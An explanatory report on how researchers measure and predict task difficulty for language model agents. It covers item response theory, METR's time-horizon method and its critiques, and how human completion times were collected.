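# Which task features predict difficulty for language model agents

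## What makes a task hard for an agent, and how difficulty is measured

A language model agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. Agents fix bugs, search the web, analyse data and look for weaknesses in computer systems. They finish some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time, and people cannot always guess which. Researchers who study task difficulty try to find the properties of a task that determine whether an agent succeeds, and to predict the result before running the agent.

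Forecasters want predictions of task difficulty so they can estimate from test scores what work agents will be able to do in a few years. Designers of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare AI systems, want to know whether a draft task is too easy or too hard without paying for trial runs. Running one agent through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, costs $350 to $500, according to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026). Developers who train agents by trial and error look for tasks of middling difficulty, because an agent learns little from a task it always passes or always fails. For people with work to hand over, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using predictions for single tasks to decide whether to use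 an AI system in a given situation, and which one.

### An agent at work

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a typical task. The agent receives a short written instruction and a copy of a program's code, and has to fix a security flaw that lets users log in with an empty password field.

The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, opens files and runs tests. The scaffold also supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory. (Many developers call it a harness, and the field uses both words loosely, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes.) In the basic scaffold that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used at the research organisation METR for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the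 model writes the next command. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a usage limit. On the login task, an agent might read the authentication code, change the password check, run the tests, read an error message and change the check again. At the end, the work passes or fails according to a scoring rule, which for this task includes a test with an empty password and a test with a missing password.

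The same model can pass a task with one scaffold and fail it with another, so researchers treat the model and scaffold together as the agent. Because an agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, they have it attempt each task several times and compute its success rate, the share of attempts that pass.

### Difficulty as a relation

A task's difficulty depends on which agents attempt it, so no single group's chance of success is enough to define it. On the task of median difficulty in *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defensive computer security, the strongest group of agents, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, has a predicted 77% chance of success, compared with 61% for a middle group and 42% for the weakest.

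Difficulty shifts as models improve. According to Anthropic, language models went from solving 40% of SWE-bench Verified to solving more than 80% in a single year, while the bug reports stayed the same. The ranking of tasks by difficulty can also change, because a new model may get much better at one skill, such as recovering from its own errors, and hardly better at another. Features that predicted failure for agents in 2024 may therefore predict it less well in 2026. A better scaffold can also reorder tasks, as can training data that contained the task or something close to it.

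### Two ways to put a number on it

One way to measure a task's difficulty is to time people doing it. Kwa and colleagues paid skilled professionals to attempt tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Their tasks range from one second to 30 hours of human time, and include a three-second multiple-choice question about file names and an eight-hour project to speed up a tool for simulating financial trades. Human completion time doesn't depend on agents' results, and everyone understands the unit. But it is expensive to collect, and it varies with who is timed, since a newcomer to a program needs longer than the person who maintains it. What slows a person down also may not stop an agent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, but fail at some simple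 spatial reasoning problems.

The other way starts from the agents' own results. A plain average of success rates will not do, because it depends on which agents happened to try the task. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, corrects for this by estimating the ability of every agent and the difficulty of every task together. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

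P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the difference is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty, and approaches zero as it falls further below.

For example, a strong agent with ability 1.5 and a weak one with ability 0 might both attempt an easy task of difficulty −0.5 and a hard task of difficulty 1.5.

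| | Easy task (−0.5) | Hard task (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent (1.5) | σ(2.0) = 88% | σ(0) = 50% |
| Weak agent (0) | σ(0.5) = 62% | σ(−1.5) = 18% |

The strong agent's pass rate is 38 percentage points lower on the hard task than on the easy one, and the weak agent's is 44 points lower. But both agents' odds of passing (passes per failure) fall by the same factor, about 7.4. The model's central assumption is that a harder task reduces every agent's odds by the same factor.

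Researchers estimate agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties together from a grid with a row for each agent, a column for each task and a pass or fail in each cell, though many cells are often empty. A computer searches for the values that best fit the results. If two tasks each have a 50% success rate, but only weak agents tried the first and only strong agents tried the second, the second gets a higher difficulty estimate.

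The result is the task's fitted difficulty. Because only the difference between ability and difficulty counts, adding 10 to every number in the table above would change nothing, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) sets the average ability to zero. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-parameter version, which also gives each task a number for how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones. It then ties the difficulty scale to how long tasks take humans.

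Fitted difficulty also has weaknesses. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) points out that item response theory derives difficulty from a population of solvers, without any theory of the task itself. The values can therefore change with the population, and a task that no agent has tried has no value. Fitted difficulty also reflects everything that makes agents fail. Krsteski and Meyer list feasibility, strict scoring and familiarity among the possible influences, so a high value may mean that a task is demanding or merely that it is broken. Finally, fitted difficulty can't explain why agents fail a task, because it is calculated from their successes and failures.

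Kwa and colleagues combine the two measures in one formula. They keep the S-shaped curve of item response theory but replace fitted difficulty with the logarithm of human completion time. (On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 minute to 10 is as large as the step from 10 to 100.) The formula expresses an agent's ability as its time horizon, the human completion time at which its fitted success rate is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) splits a task's difficulty into a part that follows from human time and a remainder that does not. If human time were a perfect measure of difficulty, the remainder would be zero for every task. Other task features matter to the extent that they explain the remainder.

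### Candidate features and how researchers measure them

Some features can be timed or counted, but most need judgement. At METR, two contractors and a researcher answered yes-or-no questions about 16 properties of each task, which METR adds up into a "messiness" score. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grade tasks using a written description of every score on every scale. Zhou and colleagues also have a model grade tasks, on 18 scales that run from 0 to an open-ended "5 or above". The table applies the main candidate features to the login task.

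| Feature | The question for the login task | Ways to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | How long does a skilled engineer need for the repair? | Timing people, or asking experts for an estimate |
| Steps | How many actions does the repair take? | Counting turns and tool calls in the record of a run |
| Feedback | Can the agent run tests before it submits? | METR: yes or no; Ge and colleagues: 1 (obvious pass or fail) to 5 (faults that are rare or hard to reproduce) |
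| Ambiguity | Does the report say exactly what goes wrong? | Ge and colleagues: 1 (vague symptoms) to 5 (exact error message) |
| Domain knowledge | Does the repair call for expertise in security? | Ge and colleagues: 1 (basic programming) to 5 (obscure or highly specialised); Zhou and colleagues: five scales for different branches of knowledge |
| Context | Does it help to know this program's history? | Comparing the times of maintainers and outsiders |
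| Novelty | Is this a common kind of bug? | METR: yes or no; Ge and colleagues: 1 (very common pattern) to 5 (rare or new) |

Kwa and colleagues define context narrowly, as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts wouldn't know, such as a maintainer's memory of earlier bugs in the same program.

A task can be impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill if it is underspecified, meaning that its instructions leave out something needed to do it as intended. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. When a leading model fails all of many attempts, the company advises suspecting a flaw in the task before concluding that the agent lacks the ability.

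Counting steps is less objective than it looks, because the count depends on the agent as well as the task. An agent that doesn't know how to proceed can run hundreds of commands. A task with more steps also doesn't necessarily require harder reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. This is much harder to pass than a single addition, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Difficulty grades from a language model can use information that the agent lacks. The grader used by Ge and colleagues, for example, sees the tests and a correct solution.

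### Regression, residuals and two scores for predictions

Regression finds the line or curve that best predicts one quantity from others. If each task is a point on a chart, with human time on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis, regression can fit the line closest to the points. With several features, it gives each one a weight, which is how much the predicted success rate changes when that feature increases by one and the others stay the same. When each outcome is a pass or a fail, researchers usually fit the S-shaped curve σ, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

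A residual is the observed success rate minus the predicted one. Suppose the fitted curve predicts that agents pass 40% of tasks that take humans an hour, but they pass one such task only 15% of the time. Its residual is −25 percentage points, so it is harder for agents than its length suggests. If vague tasks have negative residuals on average, vagueness predicts some difficulty that human time does not. Papers define residuals differently. Kwa and colleagues divide the gap by the prediction, which gives −0.625 in this example. Krsteski and Meyer use difficulty instead of success, so a positive residual means the task is harder than predicted.

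Rank correlation scores a predicted ordering of tasks on a scale from −1 to 1. A perfect ordering scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and a random one scores about 0. If the true order of four tasks from easiest to hardest is A, B, C, D and a method predicts A, C, B, D, Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, is 0.8.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well predictions about single attempts separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example with two agents and two tasks, suppose that the strong agent passes both tasks and the weak agent fails both. The successes had predictions of 88% and 50%, and the failures had 62% and 18%. The success had the higher prediction in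 three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. These predictions depend on the agents' abilities as well as the tasks' difficulties, so the AUC can be high even when the difficulty estimates are poor.

### Why the features are hard to pull apart

Long tasks tend to have more steps than short ones, and they tend to be vaguer. For example, an instruction to build a product leaves more undecided than an instruction to correct one line of code. When two features rise and fall together like this, the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other, which statisticians call confounding.

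If agents pass 80% of a benchmark's 40 short, clear tasks and 30% of its 40 long, vague ones, the 50-point gap could come from length, vagueness or both, and the results on these 80 tasks can't show which. Adding 20 long tasks with clear instructions would help. If agents passed 75% of them, vagueness would be the likely cause of the gap. If they passed 35%, the likely cause would be length or something that comes with it, such as the number of steps. Regression can make this comparison only if the benchmark includes unusual combinations of features, such as long but clear tasks, and these are scarce. Kwa and colleagues had very few short tasks with high messiness scores in METR's collection.

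An experiment avoids the problem by changing one feature of a task and leaving the rest alone, for example by deleting the error message from a bug report. Ge and colleagues suggest building such altered tasks as a follow-up to their work, because they cannot determine from a successful prediction whether a property of the code or the tests makes a task hard or is only correlated with difficulty.

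## Success rates plotted against human completion time

In 2023 the researcher Richard Ngo proposed describing AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do, counted in human working time. To measure this length, Kwa and colleagues at METR timed people on 170 tasks, ran agents on the same tasks and plotted the agents' success rates against the human times.

### METR's 2025 study

The tasks come from three collections.

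| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of a programmer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Research problems in machine learning |

A typical one-minute task is to provide a simple fact from Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to repair faulty input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent gets examples of the same data in two formats, works out the conversion rules and writes a script that applies them. Tasks of about an hour are the shortest that could be worthwhile projects on their own.

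People made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean (an average taken on the logarithmic scale) of the times of its successful attempts, except for 21 HCAST tasks, where METR's researchers estimated the time.

The agents ran on 16 models released between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to o3, and made about eight attempts at each task. Some tasks produce a score instead of a pass or fail, so Kwa and colleagues set a passing score for each. Agents had to reach the same target score that people had to reach on HCAST tasks, and match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours on RE-Bench tasks.

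Kwa and colleagues then averaged each task's success rate over all the models and plotted it against the logarithm of human time. A straight line fitted to the points slopes downward and accounts for 83% of the variation in average success (R² = 0.83). The models also tended to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between two models' results.

Human completion time predicts failure because long tasks share some other feature that causes agents to fail, and that feature can change from one generation of models to the next. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1. In 12 of the GPT-4 runs, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. The o1 agent did this in only 2 runs, but it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 passed more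 tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

### How to calculate a time horizon

The straight line describes an average over models. To describe a single agent, Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how fast success falls each time the human time doubles. Because some tasks are close variants, each task's weight in the fit is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 variants therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

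For an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, which gives σ(−1.2), or 23%.

| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | −3 | 86% |
| 15 minutes | −2 | 77% |
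| 30 minutes | −1 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | +1 | 35% |
| 4 hours | +2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | +3 | 14% |

Each doubling multiplies the agent's odds of passing by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

If an agent's 50% horizon is one hour and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of human completion time (a slope of 0.6), its 80% horizon is ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter, or about 12 minutes. With a slope of 1.2 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

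The formula also gives this agent a 99% horizon of 18 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. Thomas Kwa explains in a note for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could succeed on more than 98% of them, so every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

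Kwa also warns that the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because they all come from a curve with only two parameters. If an agent improves only on tasks near its 20% horizon, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, according to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on findings from earlier steps.

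By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019 and o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because if METR happened to choose tasks that were easy for their length, every model's horizon would rise but the growth rate would hardly change.

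### Why the high R² misleads

Human completion time predicts how hard a task is for an agent less well than an R² of 0.83 suggests, partly because Kwa and colleagues averaged over models before fitting the line. One agent may be good at speeding up code and poor at security puzzles, while another has the opposite strengths, and the average hides much of this difference. Human time is therefore a less accurate guide for someone deciding whether to give a task to one particular agent.

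The wide range of task lengths also raises R². The longest task takes people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any measure of difficulty would distinguish a question about file names from several days of programming. Most practical decisions concern tasks much closer in length. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Tasks between ten minutes and three hours cover a quarter of that scale. Because variance is proportional to the square of the range, the variance due to human time is only a sixteenth as large among these tasks, while the scatter is unchanged, so R² falls from 0.83 to about 0.23.

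Part of the line's slope may also come from combining two task collections. Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which take longer. The collections differ in more than length, since SWAA tasks need only one step and HCAST tasks can need many.

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks were equally hard for it, it would pass each about half the time, and six attempts at the same task would all have the same result for only about one task in 32.

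Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. Under the usual S-shaped curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should be unanimous (all passes or all failures), but 83% were. The curve can still fit well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that, for slopes up to about 0.69 per doubling, the same curve would result if each task had its own constant risk of failure per minute.

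A time horizon can therefore give a good estimate of the share of two-hour tasks that an agent will pass without showing which ones. Length does not distinguish the tasks that GPT-5 always passed from those it always failed.

### How much depends on the choice of tasks

If human time fully captured difficulty, replacing some tasks with others of the same length would leave the horizons almost unchanged. METR came close to testing this in early 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human completion times for only five of them.

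| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR also switched to new software for running the agents, but it attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster, with the estimated doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, even though it measured their length on the same scale. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error, which were wide. The old interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

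When a benchmark has few tasks of a given length, a model may fail them because of their subject matter rather than their length. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) gives an example from the original 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks that take people two to four hours, most of which came from security contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic, the model's developer, had limited its training in hacking, which companies treated as a dangerous skill. If so, the failures reflect a gap in one subject and are weak evidence about other tasks of that length.

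As models get stronger, the same problem arises on longer tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose descriptions or solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. Barry traced the difference mainly to RE-Bench, where the task is to improve a program or a model as much as possible, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

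### The shape of the relationship

METR's curve-fitting method also relies on the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 5 seconds to 10 or from 5 hours to 10.

Barry found that an agent's results on very short tasks can distort its horizon, even when that horizon is hours long. The S-shaped curve implies almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, yet agents occasionally fail them. Each of these failures counts heavily against a steep curve, so the best fit is shallow. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the curve became steeper. The model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

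Barry then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data. Some allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others drop the S-shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A mistake in METR's own fitting procedure had also flattened all the curves slightly, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. These changes are mostly within the published margins of error, and errors in the human times add to the uncertainty.

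Barry compared the methods by hiding one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. A version of METR's curve with a single slope for all agents gave the best predictions. This supports the Rasch model's assumption that a harder task reduces every agent's odds of success by the same factor. It also suggests that the differences between METR's separate slopes are mostly noise.

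The 80% horizon remains disputed. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR overstates it about tenfold by ignoring how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. At high success rates, hard tasks do lower the average more than easy ones raise it, because success on an easy task cannot exceed 100%. But METR fits its curve to all the tasks together, so the hard tasks already lower the success rates used in the fit. Barry's alternative curves, fitted in the same way, often give a higher 80% horizon than METR's.

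All of these analyses leave open whether difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In place of the straight line they used a spline, a flexible curve that could level off or steepen but could never turn downward:

log-odds of success = ability − b × f(log₂ t)

The same function f converts human time into difficulty for every agent. METR's curve is the special case in which f is a straight line. METR had previously fitted a separate spline for each agent, but this did not improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all 26 systems, which gave them far more data to estimate its shape.

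The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, then, a task that takes people 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an agent than one that takes 3 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

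The spline predicted success on task families left out of the fitting more accurately than the straight line did, by all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain comes from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which largely date from the period of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the two curves give almost the same success rates. Accounting for the flat stretch therefore changes estimates of past progress more than estimates for current systems.

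Tasks within the flat stretch still vary in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian give two possible explanations for a pattern like this. The difficulty may be hard to predict from any feature, or researchers may not have found the right feature yet. Their method can't show which is correct, because the only task features it uses are human time and task family.

They also plotted the ability scores that their model gives the systems. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart therefore works well as a measure of ability on this set of tasks, but its translation of ability into minutes and hours is doubtful.

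### From agents' results back to human time

Liu and colleagues started from fitted difficulty rather than human completion time in BRIDGE. Their data combine METR's original tasks with SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security contests). About half of the possible pairs of model and task have a result. That is enough for stable estimates, since deleting half of the results barely changed the order of the tasks (rank correlation 0.97).

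On METR's tasks, fitted difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute task should take a person nearly two hours. This result is consistent with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. That stretch covers only about four of the nearly 17 doublings in the data, and a straight line can fit the whole range well while missing a bend in the middle. The wide range of task lengths also raises this R², as it does in METR's own regression.

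Liu and colleagues also used the line in reverse, to estimate how long people would need for tasks that nobody had timed. They checked the method on two benchmarks that had some data on human time. In SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted the bug reports into four groups, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The BRIDGE estimates matched these groups better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each problem. For 92.3% of the tasks, the estimate was between half and twice that time, but R² was only 0.45.

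The method can't give a reliable time for a task that every agent fails, and Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of the Cybench comparison. It also can't distinguish long tasks from tasks that are hard for another reason, so a ten-minute task that most agents fail because it is broken could get an estimate of several hours. The estimated times aren't evidence that human time predicts agents' success, because they come from agents' results.

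With these estimates, Liu and colleagues calculated that the 50% horizon of the best models doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but the two calculations are only partly independent because BRIDGE takes its time scale from METR's human timings and includes METR's agent results. The agreement mainly shows that the trend holds with a different statistical method and a wider set of tasks.

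### Horizons in late 2026

By early 2026, the best agents had reached the upper end of METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 passes half of the tasks that take people about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate this length, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and few were left. None of the 228 tasks takes people longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

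On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people much longer, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models do worse. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

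A working week is well beyond the task lengths for which anyone has tested the curve's shape. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight line found on tasks of up to 30 hours continues. The curve could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become much steeper. If it flattens, an agent's time horizon could grow from a day to a week with only a small gain in ability.

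## How the human times are obtained and how far they can be off

Any error in the human times carries over to the time horizons. METR's curve depends only on the ratio between an agent's horizon and a task's length. If METR had recorded every task as taking twice as long, every horizon would double and the curve would fit the agents' results equally well. Such an error therefore can't be detected from the agents' results, and its possible size has to be judged from how METR timed people.

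### Who the baseliners were and what they earned

METR calls the people it timed baseliners. According to Kwa and colleagues, they were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, citing METR's paper on the HCAST tasks in *Against the METR graph*, reports that METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and that they made 563 attempts, about four each. They had little or no background in the particular tasks, and some tasks only loosely matched their expertise.

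METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour and offered two bonuses. Everyone who succeeded at a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. If the average was two hours, someone with a rate of $80 an hour would earn an extra $80 for succeeding and another $160 for being the fastest.

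Baseliners worked in the same software environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

The two smaller collections, SWAA and RE-Bench, were timed differently. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks, which take a few seconds, in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is too large an error for a two-second task. In RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. They were allowed AI tools, which may have raised their scores and so made agents look weaker by comparison.

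### From attempts to a task length

METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. Kwa and colleagues say they would need many more attempts to work out how people's chance of success grows with time. They also believe that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to agents. Some lacked the expertise, and others seem to have become bored or been interrupted. The pay scheme added to these failures, because someone who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task.

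Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and a third gives up after six. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful times, which gives two hours. If the third person had carried on and finished, their time would have been more than six hours and the mean at least 2.9. Kwa and colleagues expect the largest bias on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They may therefore have underestimated both the horizons of the strongest agents and the pace of progress.

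The geometric mean also gives a lower figure than the ordinary average, which in this example is two and a half hours for the two successful attempts. Thomas Kwa reports in his note for METR that the ordinary average would be about 25% higher across METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because it predicts agents' results better. They attribute this to people's times roughly following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

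When nobody has completed a task under the proper conditions, researchers estimate its length from similar tasks that people have completed and from informal trial runs that METR made to check the task. Of the original 170 tasks, 21 had estimated lengths. In the enlarged set of 228, 29% do, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and the share is far higher among the longest tasks.

In a note for METR, Alexander Barry measured how reliable both kinds of figure are. He compared baseliners with each other on tasks that several people had completed, and compared estimates with measured times where METR had both. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. When three people have completed a task, averaging their times reduces the factor of three to about 1.8.

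Human times for short tasks also include a lot of overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Five minutes of overhead is half of a ten-minute task but hardly matters in a five-hour one. The overhead inflates the horizons of older models, which could do only short tasks, and so makes progress since then look slower than it was. It may also help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, since longer instructions take people more time without necessarily making the task harder for an agent that reads them in a second.

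### The baseliners' own time horizon

The same curve can be fitted to people's results. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a human time horizon of about eight hours. The fitted value was around 90 minutes, shorter than the 110 minutes they measured for o3.

They consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up for reasons connected with their pay. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defends the human data. It argues that comparing agents with these imperfect baseliners reflects progress towards human-level ability better than requiring agents to reach a 50% success rate at every task length, because people succeed less often on long tasks. By that comparison, agents would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

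Resolving the disagreement depends on knowing why people failed. If they gave up on long tasks because another task paid better, their failures are weak evidence of how hard the work is. But if they couldn't see how to continue, the work was hard for them too, and an agent that passes half of the eight-hour tasks is doing better than the professionals METR hired. Kwa and colleagues saw both kinds of failure but didn't count how many there were of each. Either way, METR calls a task eight hours long if the people who completed it took about eight hours, or if a researcher thought it would take that long.

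### Maintainers and contractors

Baseliners come to a task as outsiders, while most paid work is done by people who know the program, the company and the history of the problem. Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment to see how much this matters, using five issues (requests for a repair or an improvement) from one of METR's own code repositories. They split one issue into two tasks because it described two unrelated pieces of work. METR's staff needed this work done, and the issues were too recent to have been in the models' training data.

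The maintainers, the employees who look after that code, recorded how long each task took them. Outside contractors from the pool of baseliners attempted four of the six tasks. Agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted all six, usually five times each. Maintainers then graded the results as they would a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed small changes before they could accept it, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

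| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | not attempted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and their work was still not always as good. The contractor who spent 113 minutes on Issue 8 scored only 0.25. The text of that issue was a single sentence saying that a statistical procedure did not reweight runs. A maintainer knew what this meant and where to make the change.

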